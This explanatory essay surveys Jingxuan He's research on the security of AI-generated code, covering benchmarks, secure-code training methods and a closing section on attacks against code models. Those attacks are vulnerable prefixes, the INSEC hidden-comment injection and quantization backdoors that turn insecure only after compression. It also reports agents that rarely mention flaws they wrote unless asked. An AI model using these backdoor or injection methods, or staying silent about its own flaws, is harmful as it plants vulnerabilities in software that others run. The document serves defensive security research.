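# What Jingxuan He's research implies about the risks of AI code generation

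## The argument in outline, and how often models write vulnerable code

Jingxuan He is a computer security researcher who studies the code language models write and the attacks these models make possible. He earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich under Martin Vechev, then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, to work with Dawn Song. The publication list of his doctoral group, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, begins in 2018 with papers that apply machine learning to older security problems, such as recovering lost information from compiled programs. From 2023, it consists mostly of work on language models.

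In *Security*, a talk at Stanford in November 2025, He asked whether AI programming is creating a new generation of "security debt". The phrase plays on "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts that create more work later. A team that accepts flawed code from a model saves time now but has to fix the flaw later, ideally before an attacker finds it. In the April 2026 version of the talk, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, He (2026) described a research programme to turn AI from a source of vulnerabilities into a tool for building secure software.

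The talks are the best evidence of He's own view, since most of the papers have many authors and often someone else in first place. Taken together, the papers support an argument with four premises:

1. Code can do everything its user asked for and still be insecure, and models often write such code.
2. Security does not arrive as a by-product of better coding. It needs its own tests and its own training.
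3. The model is itself a target, and an attacker can bring it to write flawed code.
4. AI agents, meaning language models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools, are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. That skill serves attackers and defenders alike.

These premises involve three risks. A model may write a security flaw by accident. Someone may tamper with a model, or with the text it reads, so that it writes flaws into other people's programs. And someone may use a model to attack existing software. These risks need different remedies. For example, training a model to write safer code reduces accidental flaws, but it does not stop a person from using an agent to attack somebody else's server. The first premise is about accidental flaws.

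### What a vulnerability looks like

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend to allow. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), which introduced the SVEN training method, illustrates this with a short Python function from a real project. The function fetches content, converts it to HTML and returns it for display on a web page.

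The content may be a comment written by a stranger. If the comment contains a small program between script tags, the function passes the program along, and the browser of each later visitor runs it with that visitor's access to the site. This weakness is called cross-site scripting and is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The project's developers fixed the function by changing one line, from `await self.content` to `markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`. The added call converts the characters that would open a tag into harmless text.

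A test that feeds the function ordinary comments passes both before and after the repair. A program is functionally correct if it does what its user asked, as shown by passing its tests. These tests usually imitate ordinary use rather than attacks, so a program can pass all of them and still be vulnerable.

### How BaxBench measures secure code

One function is enough to show that a model can write vulnerable code, but it is harder to establish how often this happens. He and Vechev cite an early evaluation of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types, in which 40% of the programs for security-relevant situations contained dangerous vulnerabilities. The evaluators used short completions and checked them with an automatic analyser and by hand.

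*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which has He among its eight authors, gives models the larger job of writing a whole web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers users' requests. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, including a calculator, a message board and a store for credit card numbers. Each scenario comes with a formal specification of the requests the application must answer. The researchers combined every scenario with each of 14 frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build such applications, for a total of 392 tasks across six programming languages.

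For each task, the model receives the specification and writes the code. The benchmark runs the resulting application in an isolated container, sends it ordinary requests to check that it works, and then attacks it. Security experts wrote the attacks by listing likely weaknesses for each scenario and refining the list on sample solutions from both a model and people. Most attacks use the same public interface as a user, for instance to request a file outside the permitted folder. Others inspect the data the application leaves behind, such as readable passwords in its database. The attacks cover 13 CWE types, with an average of 3.3 per scenario.

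The calculator application takes an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. In most languages, the shortest solution is to pass the text to the language's interpreter, which gives the right answer to every sum but also runs any program an attacker types instead. A safe version has to check the text first, and was 15.1% longer on average. Over the whole benchmark, the extra length was 5.9%, so security does not require much more code.

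Earlier work, including some of He's, relied mostly on static analysis, which searches code for flaws without running it. Vero and colleagues dropped it because analysers raise false alarms, miss real flaws, and need explicit support for each language and framework. Many are also paid services, which makes results hard to reproduce. Static analysis does have a theoretical advantage, because it can check every path through a program, while an attack tries only some.

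If an attack reads a secret file, the program is insecure, whatever an analyser reports, but a failed attack shows only that the program withstood that one attack. Another attack may still succeed, so BaxBench scores are upper limits on security.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, who include several of the BaxBench researchers but not He, showed how generous those limits were. They had a language model write new attacks for the same 28 scenarios. The new attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure, and a manual audit of all 71 found only one that was unsound. The new set had gaps too, since it mostly failed to look for readable passwords. The audit also turned up an exception to the rule that a successful attack proves insecurity. In both sets, attacks that exhaust a server's memory or computing time were often spurious, because the specification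 had never said how much traffic the application should handle.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Of these, 60 pass every functional test, and attacks break into 30 of the 60. Correctness is then 60%. The secure pass rate, which is the share of all programs that pass every functional test and withstand every attack tried, is 30%. The papers write it as sec_pass@1. The two are linked by the exploitable share of the working programs, here one half:

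secure pass rate = correctness × (1 − exploitable share) = 0.60 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

No attack succeeds against an application that never starts, so if the 40 programs that do not work were counted as secure, the same model's security rate would be 70%. For this reason *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, avoids giving security rates on their own.

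The original BaxBench results, from early 2025, were similar to the worked example. Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. OpenAI's o1 had the highest correctness, at 60% in the preprint and 62% in the version published at the machine learning conference ICML. The smaller o3-mini had the best secure pass rate, about 35%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs, described as "more than half" in the preprint and "around half" in the conference version. Models did worst in less popular frameworks, where fewer programs worked and a larger share of the working ones had flaws.

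*SecPI* (2026), a paper on training models for secure code, suggests that part of the low correctness may come from the unusual format, in which a model must write a whole application in one attempt from a formal specification. However, Vero and colleagues found that the formal specification raised correctness by 6 to 10 percentage points over plain text in the three models they compared. In any case, an awkward format is a better explanation for programs that fail to run than for working programs with vulnerabilities.

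Asking models for secure code helped, but unevenly. The researchers tried a general reminder to follow good security practice and a prompt that named every weakness the attacks would probe. The general reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, but did little for the others. The detailed prompt produced the highest secure pass rates but generally reduced the number of programs that worked. It is also unrealistic, as Vero and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes the developer can list every weakness in advance. In a few scenarios, including the message board, a reminder moved models from mostly insecure programs to almost entirely secure ones, so the models could evidently write secure versions but usually had not done so without being asked.

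### Newer models

All of those models are now out of date. The current evidence comes from reruns of BaxBench and from newer benchmarks that test agents in real software projects. Von Arx and colleagues retested BaxBench with later models and added 40 scenarios of their own. Patir and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, both alone and as an agent with access to files and a command line. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six agents to write it again from a description that never mentions security. They removed code at three scales (a function, a file, and a large part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. Endor Labs, which sells security products, runs a similar comparison in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, using 200 tasks from open-source Python projects.

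| Source | What the model writes | Highest correctness | Highest secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Arx and colleagues | BaxBench backends, without the resource-exhaustion attacks | 81% | 60% |
| von Arx and colleagues | Backends for 40 new scenarios | 83% | 36% |
| Patir and colleagues | BaxBench backends, as an agent | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Missing code in real projects | 91.3% | 25.1% |
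| Endor Labs | Missing or flawed code in real Python projects | 84.9% | 24.0% |

Models have clearly improved on the original 28 scenarios, although the 60% leaves out a class of attacks that the 35% of 2025 included. The improvement carries over poorly to new tasks. The bottom rows do not measure how often agents write flaws in everyday work, because Wu and colleagues chose places where real developers had once made a serious error and, among the public cases, favoured the hardest. Results on small, isolated functions are far better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, working as an agent, reached a secure pass rate of 91.6% in another benchmark that Patir and colleagues ran. How often models write vulnerable code therefore depends heavily on the task.

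The failures are more informative by type than in total. Across all six agents combined, Wu and colleagues found a secure pass rate of 34.3% where the flaw concerned memory safety, 2.4% where a server could be tricked into fetching addresses it should not, and 0.7% where the program revealed data it should have withheld. Keeping a program inside its own memory is part of writing a function well, but which data a stranger may see is a decision about how people will use the program, and no specification in the benchmark stated it. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 24.7% to 46.2% but barely changed the results for the last two types of flaw.

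Memorization distorts these scores in both directions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best performer in Wu and colleagues' tests, often reproduced the project's original code, including the flaw. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), written for Endor Labs, found that the same model reproduced the published fix from its training data in 33 of 200 tasks, which raises its score without any skill in secure coding. Its secure pass rate in that test was 19.0%.

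Another vendor, Veracode, reports only a security pass rate, so its numbers do not belong in the table. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average of 56% across more than 100 models over four years, with no improvement in that time, and 68% for the best recent model. Both companies have a commercial interest in poor results, but the academic figures are no better, which makes the vendors' figures easier to believe.

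The code already in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. When that code was unsafe, the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. Agents can thus repeat a project's existing flaws in new code, which fits He's metaphor of debt.

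### Does review catch the flaws?

Benchmarks test a model's code before developers have reviewed it. Developers can read, repair or discard that code, and if they do so reliably, the first premise matters much less. He and Vechev report the best evidence for this view, a follow-up study by the researchers who produced the 40% figure for Copilot. In it, programmers with an AI assistant did not produce significantly more security bugs than those without one. He and Vechev call the finding reassuring, but add that ruling out flaws in suggested code still takes considerable effort.

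In a different user study from 2023, by contrast, participants with an AI assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" and often believed that their insecure solutions were safe, according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites further work in which developers trusted generated code too much and skipped critical review.

Two conflicting studies of assistants from several years ago are a weak guide to how programmers work now. A programmer who accepts one suggestion at a time sees every line, but an agent may hand over a finished feature that spans many files. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily, and a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. They also write that developers review a shrinking share of agent-generated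 code, though their experiments measured agents, not reviewers.

Those experiments suggest that routinely asking agents to check their code for bugs could catch a good share of accidental flaws. When the researchers asked an agent whether the vulnerable code it had just written contained any bugs, it identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three never did. The researchers asked only about code they knew was vulnerable, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

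### Compared with whom?

Human programmers write vulnerabilities too, so a secure pass rate of 25% or 60% does not show that models do worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically lack a matched set of human-written programs. In BaxBench, for example, Vero and colleagues compared models with one another but not with programmers. Benchmarks made from known vulnerabilities have a deeper problem, because each task is drawn from code that a human developer got wrong, which automatically makes the human score on the first attempt zero.

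Direct comparisons of human-written and AI-generated code are largely inconclusive. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large-scale study, found high-severity vulnerabilities more prevalent in the AI-generated code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample from real repositories, and that AI introduced more than it repaired. The 75% is a share of vulnerabilities, not a rate per line, so it would not favour AI if people also wrote a similar or larger share of the code.

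How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that AI makes software less secure than it would otherwise be needs a human baseline, and the evidence for it is thin. The first premise is narrower, and the attacks support it directly: working code from a model is often insecure, and passing its functional tests is no reason to trust it. Volume also matters, because a model that errs as often as a person still adds more flaws if it writes ten times as much code and nobody reviews more than before.

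### Use in safety and policy documents

BaxBench has most clearly influenced other research. Patir and colleagues used it as their test of whole applications, and both von Arx and colleagues and Sun and colleagues built on its design. Policy documents state the premise in more general terms. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for work on secure code generation, arguing that current systems often produce insecure code, which could spread if experienced developers rely too heavily on AI. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists flawed code among the risks from malfunctioning AI, according to ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, a summary from an association of security professionals.

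AI companies have paid more visible attention to the offensive side of He's work. According to the biography for his Stanford talk, Anthropic and other leading laboratories use his research to evaluate models. Compagna notes that the security results Anthropic highlighted when it launched Claude Fable 5 mostly measured skill at attack, not whether the model writes safe code. Those results included CyberGym, a benchmark He co-wrote on reproducing known vulnerabilities.

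## Training models to write secure code

If the second premise is right and getting better at coding does not make a model's code secure, someone has to train the model for security or enforce it. Since 2023, He and his co-authors have published four relevant methods. SVEN, SafeCoder and SecPI train a model to prefer secure code, while type-constrained generation restricts what an unmodified model can write.

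### How SVEN works

A code model writes a program one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, shifts these probabilities by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in its initial training. SVEN, He and Vechev's method, instead places a short sequence of trained vectors, called a prefix, before the user's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The model processes the prefix as if it were earlier text, so it influences every token that follows. The prefix adds only about 0.1% to the model's parameters, and a user can attach or remove it.

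He and Vechev trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Their examples were pairs of programs from GitHub, one from before a security fix and one from after it. They observed that only the code a fix changes decides whether the program is secure, and that the rest is neutral. SVEN therefore applies different losses, the quantities that training tries to make small, to different parts of a program:

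- **L_LM** covers the changed code. Each changed token adds −log p, where p is the probability of that token under the matching prefix. The loss shrinks as the secure prefix makes the repaired code more likely, and as the vulnerable prefix does the same for the flawed code.
- **L_CT** contrasts the two prefixes on the same tokens. If q is the token's probability under the opposite prefix, each changed token adds −log(p / (p + q)).
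- **L_KL** covers the unchanged code. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to keep the model's predictions with the prefix close to its predictions without it.

Training minimizes the weighted sum:

L = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

In the cross-site scripting example, the fix added a call to `markupsafe.escape`. When training on the repaired version, L_LM makes the secure prefix more likely to produce that call, and L_CT makes the vulnerable prefix less likely to produce it relative to the secure prefix. On the flawed version, the prefixes swap roles, so the vulnerable prefix becomes more likely to produce the line without the call. L_KL applies to the code both versions share, such as the line that converts the content to HTML.

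An example with invented numbers shows why SVEN needs both L_LM and L_CT. Suppose the first token of the escaping call has a probability of 0.60 under the secure prefix and 0.20 under the vulnerable prefix. L_CT for that token is −ln(0.60/0.80), or 0.29. If training lowers the probability under the vulnerable prefix to 0.02, the loss falls to 0.03. But probabilities of 0.003 and 0.0001 would give the same loss, because L_CT depends only on their ratio, and a model with those probabilities would almost never escape anything. L_LM prevents this by raising the token's probability under the secure prefix.

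The weights balance security against correctness. For the CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, He and Vechev set w_CT to 4 and w_KL to 1.6. A higher w_CT made the model worse at writing working programs, and a higher w_KL kept the prefixes so close to the original model that they lost control over security.

### Why a small dataset was enough

He and Vechev started from three public collections of security fixes and inspected the changes by hand. They kept 1,606 programs (803 pairs) in Python and C/C++, covering nine CWE types. One collection, built by keyword matching, included a renamed directory as a security fix because the change's description contained words like "path" and "fix". Other changes mixed a real repair with unrelated rewriting, or relied on a function that exists in only one project.

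To check whether the inspection was worth the effort, they also trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same sources, about 19 times as many. The resulting prefixes were worse at both security and correctness. SVEN treats every changed line as decisive for security, so it learns the wrong distinction from edits that have nothing to do with security. It also needs few examples, because the model can already write code and the prefix only has to influence which code it writes.

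The main test used 18 short prompts on the same nine CWE types. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, checked the completions. The security rate was the share of distinct programs that compiled or parsed and in which CodeQL found no instance of the targeted flaw. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the secure prefix raised this rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%, so someone could use the same method to make a model write less secure code. A comment stating that the following code is secure had no effect.

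He and Vechev measured correctness on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems with tests. At the first attempt, the model solved 14.0% of the problems without a prefix and 11.7% with the secure prefix, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers. With 100 attempts per problem, the difference nearly vanished (41.6% against 41.0%). They describe such losses as slight, which fits the result with 100 attempts better than the result at the first attempt.

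The secure prefix also helped with some flaws outside the training data. The security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four further CWE types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13.

### Three later methods

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which moves security into instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to follow requests. Training draws at random from ordinary examples and security examples. Each security example pairs a request with a secure answer and an insecure one, such as code that creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and code that creates a weak 1,024-bit key. One loss raises the probability of the secure tokens, and a second, the "unlikelihood" loss, penalizes the insecure ones. SafeCoder has no KL term because the ordinary examples maintain the model's general ability.

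He and colleagues also automated the data collection. They filtered 145 million GitHub changes down to 150,000 by keyword and size, then ran CodeQL on the code before and after each change where they could. This confirmed 1,211 fixes. After rebalancing, 465 examples remained, covering 23 CWE types in six languages. They added SVEN's data to these.

Across six models, SafeCoder brought the security rate to about 90%. Ordinary instruction tuning raised CodeLlama-7B's security rate from 57.0% to 66.6% and its HumanEval score from 28.6% to 36.8%. With SafeCoder, the security rate was 91.2% and the HumanEval score was 35.9%. General training therefore improved the model's security, but much less than training aimed at security did.

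SafeCoder has two weaknesses. It produced little or no improvement on CWE types outside its training data in three of the four models tested. And CodeQL both selected most of the new training examples and graded the results, so a model could score well by imitating what CodeQL accepts.

*SecPI*, which He co-wrote, addresses the narrow coverage. It is meant for reasoning models, which seldom consider security unless a user asks. The researchers used a language model to search a general collection of coding problems for ones whose solutions might contain a security flaw, and it picked out 1,327. They then gave each problem to a stronger "teacher" model, DeepSeek R1, with instructions to list the relevant CWE types, draft the code, and revise it against the list. They fine-tuned the target model on the teacher's reasoning and code but left out the instructions, so the target model learned to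 go through these checks unprompted.

SecPI raised the secure pass rate of the open model QwQ 32B from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, a benchmark of smaller tasks. Training a model of this size cost less than $100. On BaxBench, the rate rose only from about 18% to 22.0%, and the researchers first had to train the models on BaxBench's format because too few of the models' applications worked.

SecPI also carried over to new kinds of flaw better than SafeCoder did. After training only on injection flaws, in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for commands, QwQ 32B wrote correct and secure code 9.9% more often on tasks about memory safety. This would make sense if SecPI teaches models to check their code, while the older methods teach them particular repairs. SecPI changed scores on a general coding benchmark by anything from a 6.8% loss to a 2% gain. Simply asking OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini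 for secure code lowered their scores on the same benchmark by 6.2% and 4.1%, so the case for SecPI over a reminder rests more on convenience and better security than on preserving correctness.

The fourth method enforces a rule during generation. A type system labels each value in a program, for example as text or as a number, and rejects operations that do not fit those labels. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that failed type checks caused 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from open models. Their method checks each token the model samples. If no continuation could turn the partial program into a well-typed one, the method sets that token's probability to zero and samples again. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it checks only complete programs.

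In one case CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects text but `num` is a number. Without the constraint, the model closed the call and produced code that did not compile. The constraint prevented this, and the model instead added `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

On two sets of short problems, compilation errors fell by 75.3% and 52.1%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose less, by a relative 3.5% for new code and 37% for repairs of code that had failed to compile. Generation took roughly 40 to 50% longer. Some errors remained because a model prevented from using its first choice sometimes produced long, aimless output until it ran out of time.

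These constraints guarantee that any finished program is well typed, whereas SafeCoder offers no formal guarantee of security. But well-typed code can still be vulnerable. In the cross-site scripting example, an ordinary type checker accepts both the raw comment and the escaped one because both are text. Programmers who anticipate the danger can give escaped text its own type, which would let the checker catch a comment that hasn't been escaped.

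### How much of the gain survives

SVEN and SafeCoder both measured security with CodeQL, and on different tasks from the ones they used to measure correctness. A model can therefore raise its security rate by writing less code. In one completion from SVEN, the model wrote only comments, which contain nothing for an analyser to flag.

Fu, Baker and colleagues found that example while building CodeGuard+, a benchmark that scores the same programs for both security and correctness (*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, 2024). It has 91 prompts covering 34 CWE types, with correctness tests for each, and uses two static analysers instead of one. On this benchmark, SVEN raised the security rate of the same CodeGen model by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 33.2 in the original SVEN paper. The secure pass rate, which here relies on static analysis instead of attacks, rose by 3.1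 points, from 26.1% to 29.1%. This was about a sixth of the 18.3-point gain in security rate.

The rest of the gain becomes clear if one sorts every 100 programs into three groups:

| Per 100 programs | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Working, no flaw found | 26 | 29 |
| Working, flaw found | 24 | 14 |
| Not working | 50 | 57 |

SVEN reduced the number of working programs with flaws by ten. On balance, three were replaced by secure programs that worked and seven by programs that did not work. A developer is unlikely to ship those seven, so there would be fewer flaws in shipped code, but breaking programs is an undesirable way to achieve that.

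Of the 91 prompts, 58 concern CWE types absent from SVEN's training data. But even among the other 33, there were 11 on which SVEN lowered the secure pass rate without lowering the security rate. On one cross-site scripting prompt, it raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100% but lowered the secure pass rate from 18% to 4%.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, used three analysers and larger benchmarks and found worse results. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with tests, SVEN and SafeCoder both lowered the models' secure pass rates. For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, they read the 69 cases in which SVEN had turned a working but insecure program into a secure but broken one. In 75% of them, the new program simply left out the vulnerable code. The same was true of 60% of the 20 cases for SafeCoder.

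Dai and colleagues also checked a few dozen of SVEN's programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable ones, while CodeQL had flagged two. Some of the lost correctness may come from applying SVEN to models it was not designed for, since He and Vechev had to adjust the KL weight for each model, but that would not explain why CodeQL missed most of the vulnerable programs.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores, using the CodeSecEval benchmark. Each task in that benchmark has tests that a secure reference program passes and an insecure one fails, according to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which describes it. Only 7.0% of SVEN's outputs and 10.2% of SafeCoder's were both secure and working, although CodeQL rated about 65% of each as secure. The 2026 paper gives no score for the models before security training, so its results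 cannot show how much of the gain from that training remains. Its figures also conflict. SafeCoder scores 3.0% on the tests alone but 10.2% on the tests and three other checks combined, even though requiring more checks cannot raise the share of outputs that pass.

Their experiments with wording are more useful. When they rewrote the comments in a prompt as a beginner's informal questions, SVEN's security rate fell by 9 points and SafeCoder's by about 3. Reversing the security advice in the comments had a larger effect, but a model that disables input validation because a comment says to is following instructions.

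In Jingxuan He's later work, BaxBench and SecPI address the main criticism by scoring the same programs on both security and correctness. SecPI's reported gains are therefore smaller than SVEN's but easier to believe.

### Whether stronger models make the training unnecessary

Fu and colleagues tested stronger models that had no security training, and all of them had a higher secure pass rate than SVEN. The last column of the table below is derived from the other two.

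| Model | Correctness | Secure pass rate | Share of working programs with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9% | 26.1% | 48% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 43.0% | 29.1% | 32% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 75.5% | 44.5% | 41% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.4% | 46.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 70.1% | 47.5% | 32% |

GPT-4 is a better choice than CodeGen hardened with SVEN, but the stronger models lead mostly because they write more programs that work. Among working programs, the small CodeGen model with SVEN had flaws no more often than GPT-4 did, partly because SVEN had broken some of the insecure programs, which removed them from the comparison. More capable models also wrote a smaller share of flawed programs, but that share fell more slowly than correctness rose.

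These models are old, but this year's tests on real projects show the same gap between working code and secure code. In 2023, a comment asking for secure code did not help CodeGen, but a security reminder now helps some models considerably. SecPI draws on this otherwise unused skill. However, the largest model in any of these training experiments had 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system, so the gains are untested on larger models and leading commercial systems.

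Constraining a model's output is an alternative to training it. Fu and colleagues required CodeGen's output to include certain safe elements, such as a check that an index lies within its array, and reached a secure pass rate of 51.3% without further training, compared with 36.3% for SVEN. But a person had to write the requirements for each prompt with the likely flaw already in mind. The evidence for the second premise strongly supports separate tests for security, since correctness scores and static analysis both missed failures. It supports separate training less strongly, because a reminder or a well-chosen constraint can sometimes work as well.

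### Who has built on the methods

SafeCoder reuses SVEN's data and its focus on changed code. Fu and colleagues followed SVEN's procedure to choose prompts for CodeGuard+, and Tessa and colleagues audited SVEN and SafeCoder partly because other researchers had widely adopted them. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) takes part of its formal framework from Mündler and colleagues. He and colleagues urged practitioners to add SafeCoder to their own instruction tuning, but outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model because SafeCoder, like SVEN, requires access to the model's weights.

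## Attacks on the code model itself

The third premise is that an attacker can make a model write vulnerable code while the model still seems to work normally. It has to seem normal because programmers would soon stop using a tool that kept giving them broken programs.

These attacks target a model's artifacts, the files and add-ons people download to run or use it. Artifacts include the model's weights, compressed copies of them, small modules that adjust the model's behaviour, and plugins that connect a code editor to it. Unlike the accidental flaws of the first premise, these flaws are deliberate. The attacks also differ from data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples and waits for a developer to train on them. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker offers other people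 a maliciously built model. In He's papers, the attacker starts from a finished model and needs control of an add-on, the text sent to the model, or the weights.

### An add-on for an open model

SVEN's vulnerable prefix is an attack on the code model itself. It lowered one CodeGen model's security rate from 59.1% to 36.8%. He and Vechev built it to test how insecure a model could become. They warned that someone could insert it into an open model and redistribute the result through Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or use it to run a malicious completion service or plugin. The attacker needs no access to the model's original training. He and Vechev tested CodeGen at three sizes, from 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and reported that correctness on HumanEval stayed close to that of the original models.

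This attack is also the easiest to catch. The prefix is active whenever the model runs, so a security test of the redistributed version would show that it writes less secure code.

### The text sent to a completion service

Commercial services keep their weights private, so an attacker cannot attach a prefix to them. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler, et al., 2024), which He co-authored, showed that an attacker can succeed by controlling only the input. "Black-box" means that the attacker can send requests and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. The ETH Zurich SRI Lab lists the paper under its original title, *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines*.

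The INSEC attack adds the same short comment to every request, above the line the model is about to complete. The programmer never sees the comment because INSEC inserts it between the editor and the service. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct was completing code that looks up a record in a database. It originally suggested a placeholder, which keeps the user's input separate from the database command. When the comment was added, it put the input directly into the command, which would let an attacker add database commands of their own.

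An automated search finds the comment by trying many variants and keeping those that most often produce vulnerable code. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the search cost at most $5.80 per type of flaw. The resulting comments mix words, code fragments, foreign characters and emojis, and most make no sense to humans. Jenko and colleagues did not publish the comments, and they told the affected developers about the attack 45 days before releasing the paper.

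Jenko and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, GitHub Copilot and several open models (StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B and the StarCoder2 family) on 16 CWE types in five programming languages. The attack raised the share of vulnerable completions by around 50 percentage points. Correctness fell by less than 22% in relative terms on every model, and hardly at all on the two commercial ones. It fell less in the more capable StarCoder2 models, probably because a capable model follows the attack's hidden comment where it is relevant and is unaffected by it elsewhere. They infer that future models may be even more vulnerable, but they tested only completion tools of that period and left coding agents to later work.

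As in the SVEN paper, the researchers measured security and correctness on separate tasks, so the results do not show how many of the vulnerable completions worked. The security measurements are fairly reliable, since a manual check found CodeQL 98% accurate on these tasks.

To show how the attack could reach a programmer, Jenko and colleagues built a Visual Studio Code plugin that quietly alters the Copilot extension. They did not try it on real users. A malicious plugin can already run any command with the user's privileges, so its owner could steal the source code without INSEC. INSEC would also let that attacker put flaws in software that other people will run, and those flaws would remain after the programmer deleted the plugin.

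A fixed comment in every request should also be easy for the company running the service to notice. Jenko and colleagues suggest that providers warn users about strings that recur unusually often, clean prompts before the model reads them, and interrupt the repeated queries an attacker needs to find an effective comment. The last measure would only partly work, because an attacker can search on an open model instead. Comments found on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 22% to 55% and 59% respectively, compared with 73% for a comment found on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself.

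### The compressed file

Large models need a lot of memory, so people who run them on their own machines usually quantize them first, storing the weights at lower precision. If a quantized format keeps one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Changing a weight from 0.26 to 0.34 therefore alters the full-precision model but not the quantized one.

Changing one weight within its rounding range has little effect, but a model has billions of weights, and an attacker can adjust many of them together in this way. Two models that behave very differently at full precision can therefore compress to the same model. An attacker can publish a model that writes secure code at full precision but insecure code once a user compresses it. The attacker needs no access to the user's machine or control over the compression software.

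In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this on large language models. They trained a model to write vulnerable code, then trained the full-precision version to write secure code while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. They used SafeCoder for both steps, swapping its secure and insecure examples for the first. The attack covered four types of Python vulnerability and worked on three common compression methods at once.

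Those methods use simple rounding rules, so an attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. The popular GGUF file format is harder to attack because its main compression methods optimize the rounding scale over whole blocks of weights. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab, He and colleagues found that approximate ranges are enough. They estimated each range from the gap between a weight and its rounded value, and a single published file could make the attack work in nine GGUF variants.

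In the table, the Llama figures come from the 2025 paper and the others from the 2024 paper. "Published" means the attacker's full-precision file, and "compressed" means the version the user runs.

| Model and compression | Security rate: original | Published | Compressed | HumanEval: original | Published | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B, 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
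| StarCoder-7B, 8-bit | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 23.0% |
| Phi-2, 8-bit | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF | 71.5% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 37.9% | 39.4% | 38.3% |

In three of the four cases, the published model is more secure than the original, which would make it attractive to careful users. The compressed copies still write working code about as well as expected. Phi-2 lost the most, nearly eight points, and Llama lost nothing. A user who checked only a coding benchmark after compressing the model would see little to worry about.

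A security test of the published file therefore does not show that the file people run is safe. The problem is worse with GGUF, because a third party usually compresses the model and uploads the result. That person can unknowingly pass the attack on to users who never download the original.

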